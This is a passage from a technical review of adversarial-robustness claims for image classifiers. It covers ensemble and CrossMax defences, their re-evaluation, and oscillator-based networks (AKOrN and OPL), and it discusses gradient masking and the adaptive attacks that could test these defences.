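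With this method, R-Blur's guaranteed accuracy was close to its accuracy under Auto-PGD at radii of about 0.5 and 1. R-Blur trained without noise still reached more than half the guaranteed accuracy of R-Blur trained with noise. This is good evidence that blurring provides some real robustness. But an ordinary network trained on noisy images did slightly better than R-Blur when the certification used the same noise as the training. When the certification noise was twice as strong, R-Blur led by more than ten points on ImageNet at a radius of about 1, probably because the blur averages out much of the extra noise. The guarantee applies to the majority vote over noisy copies, not to the network that Auto-PGD attacked, and the test covered only 200 images.

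### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) made a much stronger claim in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. They reported that, without adversarial training, they had reached robust accuracies comparable to those of the best adversarially trained networks at the full budget of 8/255. Their defence combines many predictions for each image in three stages.

The network shrinks a CIFAR image to 16 by 16, 8 by 8 and 4 by 4 pixels, enlarges each copy back to 32 by 32, and stacks the copies with the original to make an input with 12 colour channels instead of three. It adds random noise to every copy, shifts the copy by up to three pixels in each direction, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The shifts imitate microsaccades, and the lower resolutions imitate vision away from the centre of gaze.

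A small linear classifier at each intermediate layer predicts the class from that layer's activity. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that perturbations designed to fool the last layer of a ResNet152 hardly affected predictions from the early and middle layers. Attacks on early layers likewise left later ones mostly unaffected. Each attack targeted only one layer, so these results don't show that an attack on all the layers together would fail.

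The defence combines the layers' scores with a rule called CrossMax, because an attacker could defeat a plain average by making one layer produce an extreme score. CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores. It then subtracts from each class's scores the highest score that any layer now gives that class. The final score for each class is the median or, when the scores come from layers of one network, the third-highest.

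Suppose an attacker has fooled the third of three layers into seeing a dog in a picture of a cat. The version with the median works like this:

| | Cat, raw | Dog, raw | Cat, adjusted | Dog, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Layer 3 | 0 | 10 | −10 | 0 |
| Average | 1.67 | 4 | | |
| Median | | | 0 | −1 |

Averaging gives "dog", while CrossMax gives "cat". The second subtraction changes nothing here because each class's highest score is already zero. The attacker has to fool another layer as well to succeed.

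Fort and Lakshminarayanan started from a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, adapted it to each CIFAR dataset, and attacked it with the "rand" version of AutoAttack at 8/255. Their best networks combined three self-ensembles, each a complete network whose layers vote. The table gives two measures of accuracy under attack. The first appears to be AutoAttack's own running count, which counts an image as a failure after a single error. The second, the claimed robust accuracy, comes from feeding the attacked images back into the network.

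| Network | Clean | AutoAttack's count | Claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, several views only | 89.17% | 21.88% | 41.44% |
| CIFAR-10, one self-ensemble | 87.14% | 43.75% | 53.12% |
| CIFAR-10, three self-ensembles | 90.20% | 68.75% | 71.88% |
| CIFAR-100, three self-ensembles | 67.71% | 37.32% | 48.16% |

The best adversarially trained networks on RobustBench had reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100, so the claimed figures were close to the record on CIFAR-10 and well above it on CIFAR-100. With light adversarial training, the claimed figures rose to 78.13% and 51.28%.

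The CIFAR-100 network without adversarial training beats the leaderboard's best by the claimed figure but falls below it by AutoAttack's count. AutoAttack's count understates a random network's robustness because it includes chance errors. The claimed figure overstates it because AutoAttack stops at the first chance error and leaves the perturbation unfinished. The CIFAR-10 figures for the ResNet152 also come from only 128 images, which gives 71.88% a standard error of about four points.

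Fort and Lakshminarayanan considered whether the CrossMax vote was accidentally masking gradients. In one test on CIFAR-100, a self-ensemble with light adversarial training kept 57.81% accuracy with CrossMax and 39.06% when a plain mean replaced the vote's final step. They had expected a larger drop, and took this as a sign that the vote wasn't masking gradients. But the test left the random noise and shifts in place, and gradient masking from those could have protected both versions. They described no attack designed specifically for their defence.

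### The re-evaluation

A few months later, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, showed that both the randomness and the vote masked the gradient severely.

The randomness makes each gradient unreliable, so a step that helps the attacker in one run may do little in the next. The noise has a standard deviation of at least 0.1, more than three times the attacker's perturbation limit of 0.031, and two runs can place the same copy up to six pixels apart, almost a fifth of the image's width.

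In the example above, the vote makes the final score for "dog" depend only on layer 2 and keeps the score for "cat" at zero under any small change, so the gradient has no information about layers 1 and 3. When another layer's score moves into the middle position, the gradient switches to that layer, and the next step may undo the progress made on the previous one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this effect and compared it to a game of cat and mouse. The changing winners in k-winners-take-all had a similar effect.

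Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to these two obstacles with standard techniques. The usual remedy for randomness is EOT. For a vote that passes on only one layer's gradient, an attacker can use a smoother substitute, such as the average of all the layers' scores, and then test the perturbations on the real network. Robust accuracy at 8/255 fell as follows, according to the revised version of their paper:

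| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62% | 11% |
| CIFAR-100 | 48% | 14% |

The starting figure for CIFAR-10 is lower than the 72% in the original paper, so the two tests probably didn't use the same network or the same images.

The revision corrected an error in the first version's attack code. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the code let perturbations reach up to 160/255, 20 times the limit of 8/255. A change that large can replace most of an image's content, so the first version's results were weak evidence about robustness at 8/255. Fort added that the defence keeps "non-trivial robustness" against attacks within the limit.

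The revised figures partly support him, since an undefended network's accuracy falls to zero. But 11% is far below what adversarial training achieves on CIFAR-10, and close to the 9.5% that Su and Kempe measured at the same budget for a small network with a noisy V1 front end. Most of the claimed robustness disappeared even with the error corrected, and a stronger attack could lower the remaining accuracy further.

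### Do readable perturbations show robustness?

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's second argument didn't rely on AutoAttack. When an attacker changes an image to raise a standard network's score for some class, the result usually looks like the original with grainy noise. When they did the same to their own network, starting from a plain grey image, they got recognisable pictures of all 100 CIFAR-100 classes. Starting from a photograph of a pear, the attack added an edge down the middle and turned the pear into two apples. They proposed that a model whose adversarial perturbations typically make sense to people will also be robust, and called this the "Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis".

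Earlier research gives the idea some support. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that networks protected by randomised smoothing have the same kind of readable perturbations already known in adversarially trained networks. This suggests that robustness makes gradients readable, but the hypothesis depends on readable gradients making networks robust. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested this by training networks directly to have readable gradients, which made them significantly more robust.

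*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers a possible explanation by attributing readable gradients to "off-manifold robustness". A network has this property if it responds less to changes that make an image look unnatural than to changes that turn it into another natural image. Its gradient then points mostly towards natural images. The paper also distinguishes weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness, which affect readability and accuracy differently, so readability is not a simple measure of robustness.

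A larger problem is that Fort and Lakshminarayanan also produced readable images from ordinary pretrained classifiers, with no defence, by changing how the attacker searches. The attacker built the perturbation as a sum of patterns at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224, rather than adjusting pixels directly, and added random noise and shifts during the search. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, adjusting pixels alone produced meaningless noise. Adding noise to the search gave a hint of structure, adding shifts made buildings recognisable, and adding all the resolutions gave a clear picture.

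Readability can thus come from the search rather than from the network. The defence applies the same three operations to every image before classifying it: adding noise, shifting the image and using several resolutions. The gradients in an ordinary attack on the defence pass through these operations automatically, so the attack would tend to produce readable perturbations even if the network behind them were fragile. Finding only readable perturbations also doesn't show that there are no others. The demonstrations used much larger changes than the robustness tests, up to 128/255 for the pear.

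The re-evaluated network is a direct counterexample because it has readable gradients but only 11% robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues remark that these gradients had been perhaps even more convincing evidence for the defence than its results under standard attacks. Readable gradients still tend to accompany robustness from adversarial training or smoothing, and the experiments by Ganz and colleagues remain valid. But readability can't replace an adaptive attack as evidence of robustness, either for this network or for AKOrN, whose perturbations are also readable.

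Fort replies that the error count may be misleading. He reports that attacks within the limit often change an image in ways that make sense to people. If a perturbed image of a crab looks like a mushroom, a network that answers "mushroom" has arguably made no mistake. This is possible for some small, blurry CIFAR images near the border between two classes. Researchers could find out how many by showing the images that fooled the network at 8/255 to people who haven't seen the originals and asking them to name the object.

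## Oscillating neurons: AKOrN and Oscillatory Predictive Learning

Groups of neurons in the brain often fire in rhythm, and neighbouring groups tend to synchronise. One theory is that this synchrony binds features together, so that when a person sees a red ball, the neurons for "red" and "round" fire in time with each other. Miyato and colleagues presented a network based on this idea, AKOrN, at ICLR 2025. They tested it on finding objects in images and solving Sudoku puzzles. They also trained versions on clean CIFAR-10 images and found them robust to adversarial perturbations and unusually well calibrated.

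### The Kuramoto model

AKOrN takes its name and its dynamics from the Kuramoto model, a simple description of how oscillators such as flashing fireflies synchronise. Each oscillator $i$ has a phase $\theta_i$, an angle that gives its position in its cycle. The phase changes at the rate

$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i).$$

Here $\omega_i$ is the natural frequency, the speed at which the oscillator would turn by itself, and $J_{ij}$ is the strength of its connection to oscillator $j$. A positive $J_{ij}$ pulls the two into step, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite phases. The pull is zero when they are in step and strongest when they are a quarter of a cycle apart.

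With two oscillators that pull each other equally, the gap $\varphi=\theta_2-\theta_1$ changes at the rate

$$\dot\varphi=(\omega_2-\omega_1)-2J\sin\varphi.$$

If the two oscillators have equal natural frequencies, the phase gap shrinks to zero unless they start in exactly opposite phases. If the second is faster by 1 and $J=1$, the gap settles at 30°, where $\sin\varphi=0.5$, and both then turn at the same speed. With $J=0.4$, the coupling can make up for a frequency difference of at most 0.8, so they never lock.

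### How AKOrN updates its neurons

In AKOrN each neuron is a vector $x_i$ of length 1 with $N$ entries. With $N=2$ it is a point on a circle, which is equivalent to a phase. With $N=4$ it is a point on a higher-dimensional sphere and can turn in more directions. Miyato and colleagues update the neurons in discrete steps:

$$\Delta x_i=\Omega_ix_i+\mathrm{Proj}_{x_i}\Big(c_i+\sum_jJ_{ij}x_j\Big),\qquad x_i\leftarrow\frac{x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i}{\|x_i+\gamma\,\Delta x_i\|_2}.$$

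The parts of the update are these:

- $\Omega_ix_i$ turns the oscillator at its own speed, like the natural frequency in the Kuramoto model.
- $c_i$ is the input drive. It comes from the image or from the previous block of layers, stays constant during the steps, and pulls the oscillator in a particular direction.
- $J_{ij}$ is the coupling. It is now a matrix, so it can rotate a neighbour's vector as well as scale it.
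- The projection, $\mathrm{Proj}_x(y)=y-\langle y,x\rangle x$, removes the part of the pull that points along the oscillator and keeps the part that turns it.
- The division at the end is the normalisation, which brings the vector back to length 1.

Training determines $\Omega$, $J$ and the step size $\gamma$. With $N=2$, scalar couplings and no drive, the projected pull of oscillator $j$ has length $J_{ij}\sin(\theta_j-\theta_i)$, as in the Kuramoto model.

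For example, take two oscillators, $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0.6,0.8)$, which point at 0° and 53.1°. They pull each other with strength 1 and have no rotation of their own. The first has the drive $c_1=(0,0.5)$, the second has none, and $\gamma=0.2$. One step works as follows:

1. The pull on the first oscillator is $c_1+x_2=(0.6,1.3)$. The projection removes the part along $x_1$ and leaves (0, 1.3).
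2. Adding 0.2 times this to $x_1$ gives (1, 0.26). Normalisation turns it into (0.968, 0.252), which points at 14.6°.
3. The pull on the second oscillator is $x_1=(1,0)$, and the projection leaves (0.64, −0.48).
4. Adding 0.2 times this to $x_2$ gives (0.728, 0.704). Normalisation turns it into (0.719, 0.695), which points at 44.0°.

The gap has shrunk from 53.1° to 29.5°, and the drive has turned the first oscillator further than its neighbour alone would have.

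After the last step, a readout turns the oscillators into ordinary numbers. Each output is the length of a weighted sum,

$$m_k=\Big\|\sum_iU_{ki}x_i\Big\|_2,$$

where training sets the weight matrices $U_{ki}$. If both matrices leave the vectors unchanged, the readout in the example rises from 1.79 to 1.93 as the oscillators align. Turning both by the same angle would leave it the same, so it measures their relative directions.

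The convolutional AKOrN for CIFAR-10 has three blocks, each with three update steps and a readout. Each block's readout supplies the drive for the next block, and a softmax turns the final readout into confidences. A mixed version uses transformer-style attention to connect the oscillators in its last block, and its three blocks take six, four and two update steps. The oscillators can start from random directions, so two runs on the same image can give slightly different answers.

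Coupling could protect a network, because if a perturbation disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours pull them back. But an attacker can disturb many oscillators in a coordinated way. In *Adversarial control of synchronization in complex oscillator networks*, Nagahama, Miyazato and Takemoto (2025) computed the gradient of a Kuramoto network's overall synchrony with respect to each phase. They used it to find extremely small phase changes that greatly strengthened or suppressed the synchrony. Their result doesn't measure AKOrN's robustness, because they changed the phases directly and an attacker who can only alter an image cannot. But it does show that synchronisation alone doesn't guarantee stability.

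### Results on CIFAR-10

Miyato and colleagues pretrained AKOrN and a ResNet-18 on TinyImageNet without labels, then trained both on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs with the same augmentation. They attacked AKOrN using AutoAttack with EOT and a perturbation size of 8/255. The last two columns of the table cover images with common corruptions at the highest severity, and expected calibration error (ECE) is in percentage points. ItrConv has the same layout as the convolutional AKOrN but replaces the oscillator updates with repeated ordinary convolutions.

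| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on corruptions | ECE on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKOrN, convolutional | 88.91% | 58.91% | 83.0% | 1.3 |
| AKOrN, mixed | 91.23% | 51.56% | 86.4% | 1.4 |
| ItrConv | 93.46% | 0.00% | 83.6% | 5.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 94.41% | 0.00% | 81.5% | 8.9 |
| Adversarially trained (2020) | 85.29% | 57.14% | 69.1% | 13.2 |
| Adversarially trained (2021) | 88.74% | 66.10% | 70.7% | 5.6 |
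| Adversarially trained (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% | 75.9% | 20.5 |

Taken at face value, these results show that the convolutional AKOrN is slightly more robust than an adversarially trained network from 2020, even though it was not trained on perturbed images. It is also much more accurate on corrupted images than any of the adversarially trained networks. ItrConv, which repeats ordinary convolutions, showed no robustness, so the measured gain comes from something specific to the oscillators.

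However, the robust accuracies come from different tests. The adversarially trained networks were tested with standard AutoAttack, which is more varied than the "rand" version usually used for networks with random behaviour.

### Calibration and the noise control

AKOrN's low calibration error was measured on images that had not been attacked, so it doesn't depend on how good the attacks were. It also doesn't show how accurate AKOrN's confidence would be under attack.

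Miyato and colleagues describe an almost linear relationship between confidence and accuracy. They speculate that it comes from the network's energy,

$$E=-\tfrac12\sum_{i,j}x_i^{\top}J_{ij}x_j-\sum_ic_i^{\top}x_i,$$

which is low when the oscillators agree with one another and with their drives. In the two-oscillator example it falls from −0.60 to about −1.00 in one step. If the energy roughly tracked how likely an image is, the oscillators might fluctuate more on unusual images and so lower the network's confidence. In Sudoku, low-energy answers did tend to be correct. But training for classification doesn't teach AKOrN to model how likely images are, and Miyato and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves no firm link between its energy and likelihood.

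There is a simpler possibility. They also trained ResNets on images with Gaussian noise and compared them with an AKOrN of similar clean accuracy:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on corruptions | ECE on corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, noise of 0.2 | 85.2% | 22.3% | 75.1% | 2.3 |
| ResNet, noise of 0.225 | 83.9% | 25.5% | 73.6% | 2.6 |
| AKOrN | 84.6% | 64.9% | 78.3% | 1.8 |

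AKOrN's calibration advantage is only half a percentage point over the better of these ResNets, compared with more than seven points over the ResNet-18 in the main test. Noise during training therefore seems to provide most of the calibration benefit that the oscillators provide. Noise may also be part of how the oscillators improve calibration, because those in AKOrN with $N=2$ fluctuate noisily from step to step. Miyato and colleagues report no temperature scaling for any of the networks, so it is also unclear how much this one-parameter correction would have reduced the ResNet-18's calibration error. AKOrN is still three to five points more accurate than the noise-trained networks on corrupted images.

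### Two changes that remove the robustness

The noise-trained ResNets perform far worse than AKOrN under attack, so noise training alone doesn't reproduce AKOrN's measured robustness. Miyato and colleagues also changed the oscillators, raising the dimension $N$ from 2 to 4 in the mixed network and removing the projection in the network from the noise comparison.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Accuracy on corruptions | ECE on corruptions |
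|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, $N=2$ | 91.23% | 51.56% | 86.4% | 1.4 |
| Mixed, $N=4$ | 93.51% | 0.00% | 84.0% | 6.4 |
| With projection | 84.6% | 64.9% | 78.3% | 1.8 |
| Without projection | 89.9% | 0.1% | 82.4% | 4.5 |

Each change raised clean accuracy and removed essentially all of the robustness. The original network may really be less sensitive to its input, or the changes may have given the attacker usable gradients.

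Miyato and colleagues favour the first explanation and describe AKOrN with $N=2$ as strongly regularised, meaning that something in its design keeps it from fitting its training data too closely. Results on other tasks support this description. On Sudoku puzzles of the kind it had trained on, AKOrN solved 0.3% with $N=2$ and 100% with $N=4$. A network that can't fit fine detail may also not respond to the fine detail in a perturbation. AKOrN also stayed accurate under strong random noise of up to 64/255, although this is a much weaker test than an attack.

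The accuracy on corrupted images fits this explanation less well. Removing the projection lowered accuracy under attack by almost 65 points, but the drop in accuracy from clean to corrupted images grew only from 6.3 to 7.5 points. If a general insensitivity to small changes caused the robustness, corruptions should have become noticeably more damaging too. This isn't conclusive, because a network can handle corruptions well and have no adversarial robustness, as the ResNet-18 does.

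### How the projection could hide the gradient

The projection affects only how far each oscillator turns, because normalisation keeps the oscillator at length 1 even without it. A short calculation for $N=2$ shows that this difference can matter a great deal.

Let $\varphi$ be the angle between an oscillator and a fixed pull, and let $k$ be the strength of the pull times the step size. One step changes the angle to

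$$\varphi-\arctan(k\sin\varphi)\quad\text{with the projection, or}\quad\varphi-\arctan\Big(\frac{k\sin\varphi}{1+k\cos\varphi}\Big)\quad\text{without it.}$$

When the angle is small, these are close to $(1-k)\varphi$ and $\varphi/(1+k)$. The oscillator always moves towards the pull and never past it without the projection, but with the projection it overshoots if $k$ is above 1. If $k$ is above 2, it ends up on the other side, further from the pull than it started.

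With $k=5$, an oscillator that starts 0.1° to one side of the pull overshoots to 0.4° on the other side, then 1.6° and 6.3°, switching sides at each step. Three steps have multiplied the difference by more than 60. Without the projection, they would shrink it to 0.0005°. The overshoot eventually levels off, with the oscillator swinging about 35° to either side, where each step shrinks small differences to 0.57 times their size. Three steps can therefore multiply the gradient by more than 60 in one place, making it too steep to be useful, and leave it weak in another. They can also flip its sign.

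This would match both the noisy fluctuations in AKOrN with $N=2$ and the effect of removing the projection. In a trained network, $k$ could easily be large, because the first block connects each oscillator to all those in a 9-by-9 neighbourhood, but Miyato and colleagues don't give the size of the pulls. Four-dimensional oscillators can also overshoot in the same way, so this would explain the failure with $N=4$ only if training produced weaker pulls or a smaller step size there. Measuring $k$ in both networks would be a simple check.

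*Adversarial Defense via Neural Oscillation inspired Gradient Masking* (2022) reports that spiking neurons with an added oscillation term resisted white-box attacks better than ordinary leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The paper attributes the advantage of one version to gradients so steep that they vanish or explode during backpropagation, which makes it harder for the attacks to find effective perturbations. This mechanism does not make the network more resistant to the perturbations themselves.

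AutoAttack can greatly overestimate robustness when this kind of masking is present. Boytsov (2025) built a randomised ensemble of networks that kept 90.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the full AutoAttack, but only 18.2% under an adaptive attack with the same budget of 8/255. AKOrN's true robustness could therefore be much lower than its score of 58.91%.

However, perturbations of 64/255 computed on AKOrN look meaningful to people, which suggests that its gradients carry some information about the classes. Such perturbations can't replace an adaptive attack, as the network of Fort and Lakshminarayanan showed, but AKOrN's robustness may be partly real. The noise-trained ResNets, which have ordinary gradients and are about as accurate on clean images, suggest that a robust accuracy in the twenties would be unsurprising for AKOrN.

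### Oscillatory Predictive Learning

A later preprint, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, reports a much higher figure. Its authors, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, combined AKOrN with a pretraining method called X-PhiNet and named the result Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL). The pretraining uses no labels and works as follows:

1. It makes two altered copies of an image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and an AKOrN encoder turns each copy into a list of features.
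2. A predictor tries to guess the features of one copy from those of the other. This part takes its inspiration from the hippocampus, where one region is thought to learn to predict signals across a short delay.
3. A further predictor tries to match the features of the unaltered image.
4. A slow copy of the encoder follows the main one. After each update, its weights move 1% of the way towards the main encoder's weights.

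If $z^{(1)}$ and $z^{(2)}$ are the features of the two copies, and $h^{(1)}$ and $h^{(2)}$ the predictions made from them, the loss for the second step is

$$-\tfrac12\Big[\cos\big(h^{(1)},z^{(2)}\big)+\cos\big(h^{(2)},z^{(1)}\big)\Big],$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The loss is lowest when each prediction points in the same direction as its target. Habibi and colleagues then discard the predictors, add a classification layer to the slow encoder, and train the network on labelled clean images in the usual way. The predictions shape the weights during training only. Unlike a predictive-coding network, OPL doesn't reduce a prediction error each time it classifies an image.

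They tested four combinations on CIFAR-10 with the "rand" version of AutoAttack at 8/255, averaging 20 gradients at each step:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 82.17% | 0.31% |
| ResNet-50 with X-PhiNet | 82.04% | 0.17% |
| AKOrN | 84.99% | 64.98% |
| AKOrN with X-PhiNet (OPL) | 86.81% | 76.63% |

The last figure is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.76 points. On CIFAR-100, OPL reached 50.44%. The pretraining did not help the ResNet-50 but added 11.65 points to AKOrN. SimSiam, which also predicts one altered copy from another, helped too, reaching 74.80%.

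The AKOrN result also replicates the 64.9% in Miyato and colleagues' ablation. A different group trained the network and got almost the same figure, so the original measurement was not due to chance. But both groups used AutoAttack with EOT, so the agreement doesn't rule out perturbations that this attack tends to miss.

OPL's figure would be remarkable if it were a true robust accuracy, because it is higher than the 73.71% of the adversarially trained network from 2024 in Miyato and colleagues' comparison. Habibi and colleagues estimate that OPL took 358 times less computation to train. They also claim a lead of 5.34 points over the best earlier randomised defence, which reached 71.29% and uses an image generator to clean each image before classifying it. They don't report an ECE, so it is unknown whether the pretraining preserves AKOrN's calibration.

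### What the diagnostics can rule out

Habibi and colleagues ran several further tests to look for masked gradients. The table gives OPL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

The transfer attack gives the most important result here. Habibi and colleagues ran 100 steps of PGD on a ResNet-50 and gave the perturbed images to OPL. The perturbations were computed without using OPL's oscillators or weights, yet they caused more errors than 100 steps of PGD on OPL itself. Since a white-box attacker can use any perturbation that a transfer attacker can, OPL's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%. This bound removes its lead over the earlier random defence and over the adversarially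 trained network from 2024. A transfer attack outperforming a white-box attack is also one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues listed. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks may lower the accuracy further, but still give 76.63% as their main result.

The plain AKOrN kept 67.05% accuracy under the transfer attack and 64.98% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is expected to lower accuracy more because it has full knowledge of the weights, whereas the transfer attack uses perturbations from an unrelated network, but the difference of about two points is surprisingly small.

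OPL kept more accuracy under Square Attack than under the gradient-based attacks. Habibi and colleagues point out that the opposite result would have been a sign of gradient masking. This rules out gradients so poor that a random search beats them, but not gradients that are moderately misleading. OPL's random starting directions may also weaken Square Attack unless the attacker averages scores over several runs, and Habibi and colleagues don't say whether they did.

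The PGD results come from five restarts, with five gradients averaged at each step. Accuracy fell as the number of steps rose, but only by 0.4 points between 50 and 100 steps, so running the same attack for longer probably would not lower it much. This is only weak evidence that the attack was following good gradients, because accuracy also levels off when an attack follows misleading ones. Under the L2 norm with a budget of 0.5, accuracy fell only from 82.32% after ten steps to 82.11% after 100.

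Habibi and colleagues varied the number of steps but reported no results for larger perturbation budgets. Increasing the budget to check that accuracy falls to zero would have been more informative.

They also trained a version whose oscillators always start from the same state, so it gives the same answer every time. Its clean accuracy was 85.25% and its robust accuracy 76.81%. Randomness can't hide this version's gradients, so these results are evidence that OPL's result doesn't depend on averaging too few gradients. But a deterministic network can also mask gradients, as the saturating networks and k-winners-take-all did, and the overshoot calculated above involves no randomness. Habibi and colleagues appear to have tested this version with the same two untargeted attacks as the random one. Standard AutoAttack would have been a better test because it adds a targeted attack and Square Attack.

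### A narrow range of settings

In Habibi and colleagues' runs with four-dimensional oscillators ($N=4$), robust accuracy never exceeded 4.01%, while clean accuracy reached 92.10%. They conjecture that two-dimensional oscillators are coupled too tightly for single features to follow an adversarial gradient, whereas with four dimensions a perturbation can bypass the coupling. They offer no theory that predicts which settings will be robust.

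One run is evidence against the simplest version of the regularity explanation, that robustness comes from fitting the data less closely. With $N=4$ and shorter training on labelled images, the network reached a clean accuracy of only 81.65%, lower than OPL's. If the explanation were right, this network should have been quite robust, but its robust accuracy was 4.01%.

More update steps didn't help either. Raising the number of steps per block from three to five lowered clean accuracy from 86.81% to 65.36% and robust accuracy from 76.63% to 54.05%. The share of correctly classified images that stayed correct under attack also fell, from 88% to 83%. If the oscillators protect the network by pulling disturbed neighbours back into alignment, more steps should give them more time to do so. But longer updates are harder to train, so this result is only weak evidence against that explanation.

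In the OPL preprint's table of extra experiments, two runs listed with identical settings have robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, although their clean accuracies differ by less than two points. The table may contain a misprint or omit a setting. If not, OPL's measured robustness can drop sharply from one training run to the next, even though the five main runs gave similar results. The preprint also gives the length of pretraining as 400 epochs in most places but 700 in one description of the method.

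### The attack that nobody has reported

AKOrN without the projection and AKOrN with $N=4$ are almost the same kind of network as the robust version, but standard attacks fool both nearly every time. Perturbations made against either ablation should therefore transfer to the robust version better than those made against a ResNet-50, whose units and connections are quite different. Neither Miyato and colleagues nor Habibi and colleagues report trying this attack.

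Because the projection has no weights of its own, an attacker can also use BPDA, which would leave the trained network unchanged in the forward pass and skip the projection only when computing the gradient. By the calculation above, the gradient would then pass through steps that shrink small differences smoothly instead of overshooting. This approximation might be too inaccurate when the pulls are strong, so the attacker should also try keeping the projection in the backward pass but with a smaller step size. If the gradients were still erratic, the attacker could next average them over many slightly different images, as Tramèr and colleagues did against k-winners-take-all.

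The case for real robustness would be much stronger if all of these attacks failed. AKOrN's calibration results involve no attack, so they would still hold even if one of them worked.

No independent group appears to have published an adaptive attack on AKOrN or OPL. The text of Miyato and colleagues' conference poster, *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons (AKOrN)*, mentions calibrated predictions and robustness to random and natural perturbations, but not adversarial attacks. They may have left these out only for lack of space, since they still claim adversarial robustness in the published paper. Habibi and colleagues have released their code through an anonymous repository, so other researchers could run these attacks without rebuilding the network.
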